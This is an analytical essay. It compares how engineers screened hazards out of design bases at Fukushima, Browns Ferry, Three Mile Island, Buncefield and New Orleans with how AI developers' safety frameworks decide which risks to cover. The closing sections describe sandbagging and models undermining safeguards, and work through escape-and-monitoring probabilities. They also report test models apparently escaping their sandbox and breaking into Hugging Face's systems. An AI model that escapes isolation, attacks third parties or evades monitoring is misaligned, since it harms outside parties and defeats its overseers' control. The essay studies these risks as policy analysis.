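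The IAEA blamed more parties in its 2015 assessment. It criticised TEPCO for estimating the hazard mainly from historical data and adding too little margin, and it found that NISA lacked the authority to inspect plants freely or act promptly. It attributed both problems to a belief, shared by companies, regulators and the government, that Japanese plants were so safe that an accident of this size was unthinkable. Regulators sometimes avoided complex emergency drills for fear the public would conclude the plants were unsafe.

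An earlier IAEA mission, in 2011, had focused on the plant's insufficient defence in depth against tsunamis. The agency was also less concerned about NISA before the accident than after it. Its 2007 review team concluded that NISA was effectively independent in its regulatory decisions, but suggested that the law should make this clearer.

These explanations are compatible, but a captive regulator is probably not the whole story, because countries with more independent regulators often lacked up-to-date flood estimates too. Most US plants, for example, turned out after 2011 to face flood hazards beyond their original design. Old estimates based on short records were an international problem, and the design-basis method made it easy to leave them unchanged once a plant had its licence.

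By 2008 TEPCO had an estimate of the tsunami's height that was almost exactly right, so a poor hazard estimate does not fully explain the omission. Nobody made the company act on it. A stronger regulator could have demanded interim protection, and a rule for events beyond the design basis could have required waterproof rooms and spare power regardless of how the dispute about the trench was resolved. The rule seems more dependable because it does not rely on a regulator choosing the right side in a scientific dispute.

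### What the courts made of it

Japanese judges have mostly sided with the government and TEPCO's former managers over whether they should have prevented the accident. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the state did not have to compensate evacuees. The majority reasoned that even if the government had ordered TEPCO to protect the plant against the tsunami calculated in 2008, TEPCO would probably have built a sea wall designed for that tsunami, and the real one would have overwhelmed it. The real earthquake, at magnitude 9.0, released about eleven times as much energy as the magnitude 8.3 earthquake assumed in the calculation, and the water came in from a wider front. The court did not need to decide whether the tsunami had been foreseeable.

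One of the four judges dissented, partly because the government could have required watertight doors and rooms as well as a wall. In engineering terms this seems the stronger position, because a wall has to be high enough in the right place, while a sealed switchgear room gives some protection against waves from any direction. The argument is also partly hindsight, since Japanese plants had mainly relied on keeping the site dry.

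Lower courts have followed the majority. 张 (2026), in *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*, reports that on 2 September 2026 the Osaka District Court rejected a claim against the state, finding that regulation could hardly have averted the accident. The court ordered TEPCO to pay some of the 221 plaintiffs a total of about 90 million yen. The plaintiffs had asked for 2.9 billion and said they would appeal.

The cases against the managers depended more directly on whether they could have foreseen the tsunami. Prosecutors had declined to charge them, but a citizens' panel forced a trial of three former executives for professional negligence. Two courts acquitted them because the 2002 evaluation was not reliable enough to oblige them to stop the plant. In March 2025 the Supreme Court made the acquittals of the two surviving men final. In a separate shareholder lawsuit, a Tokyo court ordered four former executives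 in 2022 to pay TEPCO 13 trillion yen. According to *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*, the Tokyo High Court overturned that order on 6 June 2025 because the executives could not reasonably have predicted so large a tsunami.

In January 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed the appeals in nine group lawsuits, leaving TEPCO liable but not the state. The Japan Times' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026) describes a settlement in August, and Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026) reports that a Sendai High Court ruling on 16 October again required TEPCO to pay. These payments are not evidence that TEPCO should have foreseen the wave, because Japanese law requires the operator of a nuclear plant to compensate victims whether or not it was at fault.

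The acquittals, for their part, do not show that TEPCO screened the tsunami correctly. A criminal court has to ask whether the evidence was strong enough to blame an individual for keeping a plant running. An engineer who uses a frequency cut-off has a much lower bar to meet. Take someone who in 2008 gave the government's evaluation only one chance in ten of being right, and thought the trench would otherwise stay quiet. The frequency of a large tsunami-causing earthquake off Fukushima would then have been

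0.1 × 0.002 = 0.0002 per year,

or once in 5,000 years. That is still twice the threshold of 10⁻⁴ at which an event enters the design basis under the NRC's draft guide of 2026. Not every such earthquake would send a 15-metre wave to the plant, so the true figure for the wave would be lower, and Japanese regulators had no such threshold in 2008. But on these numbers even a confident sceptic would have had trouble justifying a plant with no protection against the wave at all.

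## Other accidents that screening had left out

At Fukushima, TEPCO put off a decision about a tsunami that its own engineers had calculated. Accidents elsewhere followed different mistakes. Designers, regulators and planners have:

- counted on two safety systems to be separate when one fire could reach both (Browns Ferry, 1975)
- concentrated on the largest accident and neglected smaller ones that it did not cover (Three Mile Island, 1979)
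- left one part of a storm out of the combination they designed for (Le Blayais, 1999)
- dismissed a scenario as not credible although similar accidents had happened abroad (Buncefield, 2005)
- removed severe storms from the record before choosing the storm to design for (New Orleans, 2005)

### One candle at Browns Ferry

At the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, the cables for duplicate emergency cooling systems ran through the same room, directly below the control room.

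The regulator had already considered fire. From 1971, General Design Criterion 3 required designers to minimise the probability and effects of fires. NRC's *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975 Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) also lists a guide from February 1974 on keeping electrical systems physically independent. But Browns Ferry had received its construction permit in 1966, before either existed.

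On 22 March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant were resealing a hole in the wall between the cable room and the Unit 1 reactor building. According to the NRC's *Cable Fire at Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant* (1975), they had opened it to add cables, and the air pressure was slightly higher on the cable-room side. A worker held up a lit candle to look for leaks, and the draught pulled the flame into the polyurethane foam of the temporary seal. *40th anniversary of Browns Ferry fire*, by the campaign group Beyond Nuclear, puts the damage at more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them safety-related. Lochbaum's *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (2016) reports that Unit 1 lost all of its emergency core cooling systems and Unit 2 lost most of them. The operators used ordinary pumps to keep Unit 1's core covered with water, but designers are not allowed to count on such pumps in a design-basis analysis.

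The single-failure criterion could have exposed this problem, because a fire in the cable room would have counted as one failure that disabled both sets of pumps. But somebody had to trace the cables to see this.

Collins, Levine and colleagues (1976) wrote in *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* that the regulator had approved the plant based on the knowledge of its time, and that many things that seemed evident after the fire had not been evident before. Their group still found serious design inadequacies and made more than 50 recommendations, according to NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Special Projects*. Their defense of the regulator is only partly convincing, because engineers could have learned without a nuclear accident that cables in the same room can burn together.

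In 1980 the NRC adopted a fire protection rule, 10 CFR 50.48, with detailed requirements in Appendix R. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fire When Not Ready* explains that owners had to assume a fire in each area of the plant and show that at least one system able to cool the core would survive it. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the main ways of doing this were to keep duplicate cables at least 20 feet apart or to install fire barriers and suppression equipment. Owners did not have to estimate how often a fire would start. The NRC's *Overview of Post-Fire Operator Manual Actions* explains that the agency sometimes let owners rely on staff to operate equipment by hand where they could not separate it. This protection is weaker because it depends on people reaching the right valve during a fire.

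### A small leak at Three Mile Island

Small pipe breaks were formally part of a reactor's design basis, but the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the NRC had given most of its attention to large breaks.

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania opened to reduce pressure and then failed to close. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took this to mean that it was shut. Coolant escaped for more than two hours. The emergency pumps started automatically, as designed. But the valve was on top of the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the system's pressure, and the leak drew water up into it while steam was forming elsewhere. The operators saw the high water level, feared that the system was too full, and cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a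 minute to less than 100. The President's Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the pumps alone.

The analysis of large breaks also failed to cover the hydrogen produced at Three Mile Island. During licensing, the owner and the NRC had agreed that hydrogen would not build up significantly in the containment building for weeks after a large break. That would be true only if the emergency pumps kept the fuel reasonably cool. The accident at Three Mile Island was supposed to be less severe than a large break, but steam reacted with the hot metal around the fuel, and within ten hours there was enough hydrogen to burn and raise the pressure in the building by 28 pounds per square inch.

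The risk was already known. The *Reactor Safety Study* had found that small breaks were much more likely than large ones and could have the same consequences. The President's Commission said that, on the study's figures, the United States should have expected such an accident within the 400 reactor-years its plants had already run. Pigford, a member of the commission, stressed in his separate statement, *Supplemental View*, that analysts had predicted this type of accident. But the NRC had not used the study systematically when reviewing designs.

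The same kind of valve had stuck open in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators also interfered with the emergency pumps. But that reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and someone closed a second valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer, an NRC official and an engineer at another power company each pointed out the danger of operators misreading such a leak, but nobody passed a warning on to the plants.

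Physics Today quotes the commission's conclusion that, given these deficiencies, an accident like Three Mile Island was "eventually inevitable". In 1979 the commission thought that at most a few tons of fuel had melted. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* reports that engineers later found about half of the reactor's fuel had melted, though little radioactive material reached the public.

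The NRC's new requirements of 1980 included better analysis of small breaks, a direct indication of whether relief valves were open, and instruments to warn of poor core cooling. Plants also rewrote their emergency procedures so that operators could respond to symptoms, such as a rising core temperature, without first identifying the accident. This change seems the most useful for screening, because it helps even when nobody has analysed the accident in advance.

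### Waves on top of high water

The French rule for flooding at nuclear plants did consider combinations of events. According to the regulator, ASN, designers of a plant on an estuary calculated three water levels and used the highest. The first combined a thousand-year river flood with a very high tide, the second a thousand-year storm surge with a very high tide, and the third a dam collapse with a river flood and a moderate tide.

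All three levels are for still water, but at Le Blayais, on the Gironde estuary near Bordeaux, the wind on the night of 27 December 1999 also raised waves on top of the high water. EPTA's *Monitoring safety and security in nuclear installations* reports that the waves washed over the dikes and flooded the basements of two fuel buildings. The water disabled some emergency cooling pumps at two of the four reactors, and the storm also disrupted power lines, but enough equipment survived to cool the fuel.

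Surges and waves tend to come together because the same wind causes both, so multiplying their frequencies as if they were independent would greatly underestimate how often they coincide. An official report on a local flood in 1981 had warned against underestimating the combined effects of tide and storm, and had described real waves on the flooded plain. EDF, which owns the plant, had accepted that the dikes needed to be higher but had not yet raised them.

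EDF then recalculated the design flood for all its sites. ASN describes the additional causes EDF had to consider, including intense rain, burst water tanks and rising groundwater. In 2013 the regulator replaced the old rule with a guide that defines a wider set of floods and combinations. This is an improvement, though designers can still list only the combinations they think of.

### The petrol cloud at Buncefield

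Planners and operators at fuel depots like Buncefield, north of London, assumed that the worst credible accident was a large fire in a pool of spilled petrol. They expected the low walls around the tanks, called bunds, to hold the petrol while firefighters fought the fire. The HSE, which advised local authorities on nearby building, did consider an explosion of petrol vapour, but only from the area where road tankers were loaded, and judged that a pool fire would do more harm off the site. According to the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board, a huge vapour cloud from the storage tanks was not considered "sufficiently credible".

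On 11 December 2005, a pipeline was filling a tank at the Buncefield depot with petrol when the tank's level gauge stuck. A separate switch that should have stopped the flow also failed. The tank was full by about 05:20, and roughly 400 cubic metres of petrol poured from the top over the next 40 minutes. As the petrol fell, it broke into droplets and evaporated quickly. The vapour rose over the bund walls, which were built to contain liquid, and spread about 250 metres in all directions. It exploded at 06:01. CMS's *Buncefield Investigation Board publishes Final Report* records 43 injuries. Nobody died, probably because the offices and car parks next to the depot were nearly empty early on a Sunday.

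The explosion was also far more violent than theory predicted. A petrol cloud burning in the open, away from dense pipework, should produce only enough pressure to break windows. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Explosion Mechanism Advisory Group report* said that no hazard assessment of the depot would have anticipated so severe an explosion. It suggested that trees and undergrowth beside a lane might have accelerated the flame. Ord and colleagues would call this underestimate of the explosion a failure of theory.

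Even so, a search of past accidents would have given planners reason to doubt the assumption. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board found seven earlier incidents with some similarity, though it had at first accepted the common view among British experts that the explosion was unprecedented. At least four of the seven began with an overfilled petrol tank: Newark in 1983, Naples in 1985, Jacksonville in 1993 and Laem Chabang in Thailand in 1999. The board cautioned that the similarity might be superficial, partly because some of the other sites had more obstacles to speed up the flame. But planners did not need a perfect match to take the scenario seriously. The later criteria of Tugnoli and colleagues keep a recurring type of release in the analysis even if its estimated frequency is low.

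The HSE now advises against any new building that is normally occupied within 150 metres of the bunds at large petrol depots. HSE's *Land use planning advice around large scale petrol storage sites* defines these depots partly by the height of their tanks and how fast they are filled, so the rule reflects how the accident happened. Some workplaces are still acceptable between 150 and 250 metres, although a cloud like Buncefield's could reach them. The HSE based the zones on risk, which includes how rarely such explosions happen. The depots also had to improve their protection against overfilling, which seems the more important change because the new planning advice leaves existing buildings in place.

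### The storm that New Orleans planned for

In 1965 Congress approved a plan to protect New Orleans against a "Standard Project Hurricane". The Lens' *New Orleans’ flood protection system* (2014) quotes its definition as the most severe combination of weather conditions "considered reasonably characteristic of the region". This wording let planners treat the worst storms as uncharacteristic. They left out some severe past hurricanes as outliers, according to the legal scholar Doug Kysar, whom Legal Planet cites.

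Designers of flood walls need to know about outliers. Suppose a century of records contains two storms that would overtop a planned wall. This suggests that the wall will be overtopped about once every 50 years. If the designer removes both storms from the record, it will appear that this never happens.

The Army Corps of Engineers, which designed the system, expected the standard hurricane about once in 200 years. The Independent Levee Investigation Team (2006) puts the interval at 200 to 300 years and compares the storm to a fast-moving Category 3 hurricane, the middle of the five-category wind scale. Even if the 200-year estimate was right, there was an 18% chance of at least one storm that severe in the 40 years to 2005.

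When Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005, New Orleans's hurricane protection system broke in about 50 places, and more than 1,500 people died. A storm's wind category is a poor guide to the flood it brings. Katrina had weakened to Category 3 by landfall, but its stronger winds offshore had already built up a storm surge that Woolley and Shabman (2008), in a report for the Army Corps of Engineers, call the highest yet recorded at landfall in North America.

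The choice of storm explains only part of the disaster. The Congressional Research Service (2006) cited preliminary evidence that three major breaches in the city happened before the water reached the top of the walls, and so within the walls' design conditions. The Lens reports that most of the breaches did not come from surge overwhelming the levees. Engineers and storm researchers commissioned by the state also blamed construction and outdated data. One of them, Ivor van Heerden, told Restoration & Remediation that the Corps had carried on as before after the official storm standard changed. He also said that in 1985 the project's head had told staff to ignore a correction to the ground level, which left some walls as much as two feet lower than claimed. He estimated that walls of the intended height in the Lower Ninth Ward would have been overtopped for 1.5 hours instead of 4.5.

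After Katrina, the Corps replaced the single design storm with calculations for a large set of simulated storms, which makes it harder to leave out an inconvenient one. Congress chose protection against a flood with a 1% chance of happening each year, nominally a lower standard than the old one. But the Corps built the new walls much better and designed them to stay standing if water flowed over them.

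### Earthquakes larger than the design

A hazard can exceed the design estimate without causing a serious accident. On 16 July 2007, a magnitude 6.6 earthquake struck near TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant on the Sea of Japan coast. Instruments at Unit 1 recorded a horizontal acceleration about two and a half times the design value. All the reactors that were running or starting up shut down safely. A transformer burned for about two hours, and a small amount of slightly radioactive water reached the sea. Inspectors found no significant damage to the main safety systems, though no reactor restarted for nearly two years.

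On 23 August 2011, a magnitude 5.8 earthquake in Virginia shook the North Anna plant at roughly twice its design acceleration. The plant lost power from the grid, and its four emergency diesel generators started. One developed a coolant leak, so the staff replaced it with an extra generator kept for blackouts. Some of the steel casks of spent fuel, each weighing over 100 tons, slid a few inches. The NRC allowed the reactors to restart within three months.

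The earthquake estimates were wrong at both plants, but margins in the design made up for the error. Engineers assume that steel is weaker than it usually is, and a steel frame can bend a long way before it breaks. Japanese rules also required the most important reactor buildings to withstand three times the sideways force required of ordinary buildings, whatever the local earthquake estimate. North Anna was also lucky that the strong shaking lasted only a few seconds.

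Not every structure has this kind of margin. *Dike reinforcements follow assessment* (2021), from IRSN, France's nuclear safety institute, describes a dike near the Tricastin plant that had no design margin for an earthquake above the reference level. IRSN's experts recommended reinforcing it. Floods are harder to cover with such margins, as the flooded basements at Fukushima and Le Blayais showed.

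### How often exclusions fail

The five accidents are a poor basis for estimating how often screening goes wrong. When engineers exclude a scenario and it never happens, no inquiry examines their reasoning. Five failures would be a terrible record if engineers had excluded 500 scenarios but a very good one if they had excluded five million, and nobody knows how many they have excluded at the world's plants and flood defences. I also grouped the cases by type of mistake, so they can't be used to tell which mistake is most common.

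It is just as easy to make the opposite error and conclude from a long run without accidents that the exclusions were sound. Suppose a team wrongly dismisses an accident that happens on average once in 1,000 years. There is a 96% chance that it won't occur during a plant's 40-year life, in which case the mistake goes unnoticed. A plant can have many such exclusions and still run for years without an accident.

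The same bias affects the warnings. Someone had noticed a relevant problem before most of these accidents, but the cases, like those in the Process Improvement Institute's review, include only accidents. An owner deciding how much to worry about a warning like the one from Davis-Besse would also need to know how many similar warnings were not followed by an accident.

A few sources cover sites whether or not they had an accident. In 2014 a Japanese court in Fukui, ruling on the Ohi nuclear plant, counted five occasions in under ten years when shaking had exceeded the design level, at four of the country's fewer than 20 nuclear sites. An appeal court later overturned the ruling for other reasons. The five occasions amount to at least one per 40 site-years, whereas engineers now usually aim for a design level that shaking exceeds less than once in 10,000 years. The comparison is rough because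 two of the five came from the 2011 earthquake, several of the design levels dated from older rules, and some were exceeded only at certain frequencies of vibration. Still, these qualifications don't account for the whole gap.

As far as investigators could tell, the shaking itself caused no serious release in any of the five cases or at North Anna. Six cases are too few to be very reassuring. If each had carried a 39% chance of a serious accident, there would still have been a 5% chance that none of the six would have had one.

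The best count for floods comes from the American reassessment after Fukushima, in which about two-thirds of plants faced flood hazards beyond their original design. It covered plants that had never flooded, so it avoids the bias of studying only disasters. However, it compares new estimates with old ones, and the new ones may be too pessimistic.

There is no comparable count for chemical plants, but benchmark exercises give some indirect evidence. Besides the exercise with seven teams, Lay and colleagues describe one in the 1990s in which 11 teams' estimates for an ammonia store also differed widely. When estimates for the same store differ that much, most of them must be badly wrong.

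## The plausibility test in AI developers' frameworks

An engineer who excludes an accident from a reactor's design basis usually has to argue that it is impossible or very rare. OpenAI and Meta have published criteria for deciding which risks their safety frameworks cover. Both companies ask whether someone can describe how a harm would happen, and neither asks how often it would occur.

### What counts as plausible

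OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three Tracked Categories, which are capability areas that the company measures in its models and ties to required safeguards. They are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI tracks a capability if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

- Plausible: it is possible to identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI would enable severe harm.
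- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021 or so.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm immediately, or would have no feasible way to put it right.

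The plausibility criterion has no frequency threshold. For the two diesel generators that share an oil tank, explaining how one bad delivery would stop both is enough to identify a causal pathway, whether such deliveries happen once a decade or once in a million years. The criterion is close to Primatech's definition of a credible event as one that is possible though rare, and it includes far more events than the NRC's draft cut-off of 10⁻⁶ per year.

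Leaving out the frequency seems sensible. Nobody has the data to estimate how often a new kind of AI model would help someone make a biological weapon, and the chance of a mistake in the argument behind any very small estimate would be much larger than the estimate itself.

However, OpenAI does not say how detailed the pathway must be. It describes "long-range autonomy" as a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. That sounds like a causal pathway, but OpenAI decided not to track the capability because the threat model was not yet mature enough. Either a pathway needs more detail than the criterion suggests, or long-range autonomy failed the measurability criterion. OpenAI gives general reasons for leaving such capabilities untracked but doesn't say which criterion each one fails, so an outsider would find it hard to challenge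 a particular decision.

A harm that nobody has described fails the plausibility test, just as an unforeseen event is not a postulated initiating event in nuclear safety analysis. OpenAI says it reviews its categories periodically and when it learns something important, but these reviews help only if someone is looking for harms that have not yet been described.

OpenAI credits Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 with informing its criteria. Meta's four criteria were that a risk be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Its plausibility test was stricter than OpenAI's because Meta had to identify a causal pathway and also be able to define a threat scenario along it that could be simulated. For instance, testers might see how far a model gets in attacking a practice network.

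Requiring simulation gives evaluators something concrete to test, but it excludes threats that are hard to stage, such as a campaign to influence voters over several years or a model that behaves well because it has recognised a test. OpenAI doesn't require simulation, but its separate "measurable" criterion has much the same effect. I think keeping the criteria separate is slightly better, because OpenAI can then admit that a risk is plausible and that it has no good way to measure it.

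### Exclusions on other grounds

A risk has to meet all five of OpenAI's criteria, so failing any one of them is enough to keep it out. The chemical-plant criteria of Tugnoli and colleagues work the other way round, because the most cautious classification applies. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a risk really does meet all five criteria, and that OpenAI's staff judge each criterion correctly nine times in ten, independently of the others. They would then track the risk with a probability of

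0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59,

and would wrongly leave it out about four times in ten.

A developer can exclude a risk for reasons other than likelihood, as OpenAI did when it moved nuclear and radiological capabilities out of its Tracked Categories in 2025. One of its reasons did concern likelihood, since anyone building a bomb needs fissile material and specialised equipment. But OpenAI also argued that the subject could not be fully studied outside a classified setting, which has no bearing on how likely or how bad an attack would be. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous questions about such weapons, and tests whether they do.

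OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework entirely, saying that it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists other measures that would address persuasion instead, including investigations of influence operations and limits on using OpenAI's products for political campaigns.

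The second reason resembles the NRC's argument for leaving airliner attacks to the government, but the NRC could name the agencies responsible. OpenAI cited its support for technical standards and state laws on labelling AI-generated content, which would address only part of the problem.

The "net new" criterion could also exclude a growing risk if the comparison date kept moving. Suppose each new model makes a certain attack 20% cheaper than the model before it. No single model changes much, but after ten models the cost is

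0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

of what it was at the start, a reduction of almost nine-tenths. OpenAI's use of 2021 as an example date avoids this problem. Elsewhere it is less strict. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI allows itself to relax its own, provided that it says so publicly, judges that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and remains more protective than the other company.

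### Research Categories

OpenAI puts some of the capabilities that fail its criteria into Research Categories. There are five:

- long-range autonomy
- sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in safety tests than it would in real use
- autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model survives, copies itself and acquires resources
- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving the people or systems that oversee the model
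- nuclear and radiological capabilities

OpenAI commits to developing threat models for the capabilities in its Research Categories, working on ways to measure them, and publishing summaries where feasible. It also lists "potential responses". For instance, if a model reaches the "High" capability level in a Tracked Category, staff would have to write a report on safeguards against the model itself causing harm. For sandbagging, they might assume a cautious upper bound on what the model can do. Research Categories are a little like accidents beyond a reactor's design basis, for which owners still have duties, though OpenAI sets these duties itself.

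Sandbagging and undermining safeguards belong in a different class from nuclear weapons, because their main danger is what they do to the protections against every other risk. Nuclear engineers would call them possible common causes of failure. Suppose that a test environment stops 99 out of 100 attempts to escape, and that monitoring catches 99 out of 100 of those that get through. If the two protections fail independently, one attempt in 10,000 succeeds unnoticed. But if a model able to escape can also evade the monitoring half the time, the probability is

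0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005,

or one in 200, which is fifty times as high.

It is therefore odd that such capabilities get lighter treatment than the risks they could lead to. OpenAI's defence is that it cannot yet measure these capabilities rigorously, and a threshold based on a bad test could be worse than none. This explains why there is no threshold, but not why safeguards should wait for one.

### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind choose

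The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework starts with the routes by which a model could cause severe harm. For each route, the company identifies the minimum capability a model would need to play a part, which it calls a Critical Capability Level. The framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the automation of AI research. It also has a more exploratory section on models that might resist human control.

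Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It now publishes risk reports explaining how its models' capabilities, the ways they might cause harm, and its safeguards relate to one another. The main threats it considers include chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by the models themselves, and automated research.

Both companies begin with routes to harm, as OpenAI does, and neither relies on a frequency cut-off like those used for reactors. The companies differ most over which risks to include. Google DeepMind included manipulation in 2025, the year OpenAI removed persuasion. They were assessing much the same technology, so whether a risk belongs in a framework depends partly on how each company defines severe harm.

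OpenAI does not cite nuclear or chemical safety to justify its exclusions. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* cites as models ISO 42001 (an international standard on managing AI), the risk framework of NIST (the US standards agency), and an early proposal from METR (an organisation that tests AI models). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, treats nuclear power as a standard to aspire to. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough, and OpenAI doubts that it can yet make one for AI as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Anyone who defends OpenAI's exclusions by pointing to reactor design is therefore making an argument that OpenAI has not made in these documents.

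### Lists set by law

Since 2025, the EU's code of practice has required companies that sign it to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Signatories must also look for other risks. They cannot exclude any of the four by arguing that it fails their own plausibility test, just as a reactor designer cannot exclude the largest pipe break by arguing that it is rare.

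California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

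OpenAI published its governance framework in May 2026 to meet both sets of rules. OpenAI (2026) says the older Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The two documents treat several risks differently.

| Risk | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Covered, with three tiers of capability |
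| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked | Covered, with three tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research Category | Covered, but OpenAI is still developing its threat models |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked | Covered under loss of control |
| Autonomy and evading oversight | Research Categories | Covered under loss of control, with "exploratory" tiers |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Left out | Covered, with an "exploratory" approach and no published tiers |

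The legal definition also includes much smaller disasters. The Preparedness Framework's threshold is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The governance framework's thresholds are 50 deaths and $1 billion, which are lower by factors of at least 40 and 200.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its commitments, then brought it back about a year later as harmful manipulation, apparently because of the outside rules. It has only begun to work out how to assess this risk, and it believes monitoring a model after release will often work better than testing beforehand. That may be true of influence operations, which depend on how people use a model, but it means OpenAI can list the risk without setting any threshold that would delay a release.

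California's rule measures harm one incident at a time, so it can miss harm that is large only in total. If criminals used a model to commit 10,000 unconnected frauds costing $200,000 each, the total would be $2 billion, twice the threshold, but no single fraud would come close to it. Reactor designers would recognise this gap, because splitting one pipe break into a hundred scenarios can likewise put each scenario below a frequency cut-off. California's limit may still be reasonable, since ordinary laws against fraud already apply.

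### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The models got out onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. No human had told them to. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, who thought it was the first instance of "something quite autonomous doing something like that".

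This kind of danger had already met OpenAI's plausibility test. In April 2025, fifteen months before the incident, OpenAI wrote under cybersecurity that models might bypass the safeguards that constrain them, "such as sandboxing or monitoring services" (a sandbox is an isolated environment for running software). It warned that this could compromise its ability to track and reduce every other risk.

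One could still call the incident the result of an exclusion. In its framework, OpenAI had warned about models that combined cyber skill with long-range autonomy. It tracked cyber skill, but long-range autonomy, like undermining safeguards, was only a Research Category and so had no threshold of its own. However, OpenAI had neither overlooked nor dismissed the danger, and had attached safeguards to it.

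The required safeguards depended on how OpenAI was using the model. At the High level in cybersecurity, the framework required safeguards against misuse before external release, and safeguards against misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions, before large-scale internal use. Testing a model is arguably neither external release nor large-scale internal use. During development, a High model needed "appropriate security controls", and only a model at the next level, Critical, needed the full set of safeguards. The framework let OpenAI apply its rules earlier if it forecast a severe risk, but did not always require it to.

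This looks like partial design, as with the battery that runs a pump for only eight hours. OpenAI's strongest requirements for a High model took effect at deployment, and the accident happened before that. The governance framework of May 2026 came a little closer to covering the accident, because OpenAI applied it to some internal uses in which a model might get around oversight.

There is also good evidence that OpenAI misjudged the model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, cites OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that monitoring focused on the work the company considered riskiest, and did not cover every training run or other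 use in which models had access to tools. Staff had, in effect, screened the company's activities and set aside some that seemed safe enough. Process engineers make the same kind of mistake when they mark a deviation "no credible cause" because nothing has gone wrong before.

It is less clear that anyone broke the framework's rules. OpenAI lists several arguments staff can make for why a misaligned model would not cause severe harm, including that oversight is effective and that the system's design leaves the model no way to take harmful actions. OpenAI calls these potential arguments and does not say how many staff must make. Staff who relied mainly on isolation could therefore have believed they were following the framework.

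Khlaaf attributes the incident to a faulty task set-up and weak sandboxing. If she is right, OpenAI could have prevented it with more careful engineering, without a better theory of rogue AI. This fits well with partial design and with a failure of judgement, but less well with the idea that OpenAI's criteria were at fault, because ordinary security practice would have called for strong isolation however the risk was categorised.

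A second incident complicates Khlaaf's explanation. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September a research model in training got around network restrictions and gained limited internet access. By then OpenAI had spent two months strengthening its isolation. The new defences may have had another ordinary flaw, but when different flaws keep letting capable models out, treating each one as a separate mistake becomes risky, and the explanation has to include the models' skill at finding flaws.

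The incident caused far less harm than the framework's threshold for severe harm, so the framework did not have to prevent it for its own sake. It matters as evidence about a protection that is also needed to handle much larger risks. Engineers at nuclear plants treat a failed backup generator the same way, even if the plant never loses power.

I would therefore classify it mainly as partial design, made worse by a misjudgement about one model. The plausibility test worked, since OpenAI identified the danger and wrote it down, but the resulting requirements began too late.

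### Whether it was foreseeable

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His office called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because, it said, OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (L.A. Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Bonta also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the environment before the attack, and that this was one of 80 known incidents. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them.

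No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". That may be a fair complaint about the choice of defendant, but it is a weak answer on foreseeability, because a problem that every major company has identified is foreseeable. OpenAI's 2025 text also makes foreseeability harder for it to dispute, because OpenAI wrote that warning itself. TEPCO's former executives could argue that the earthquake evaluation was unreliable and came from another body.

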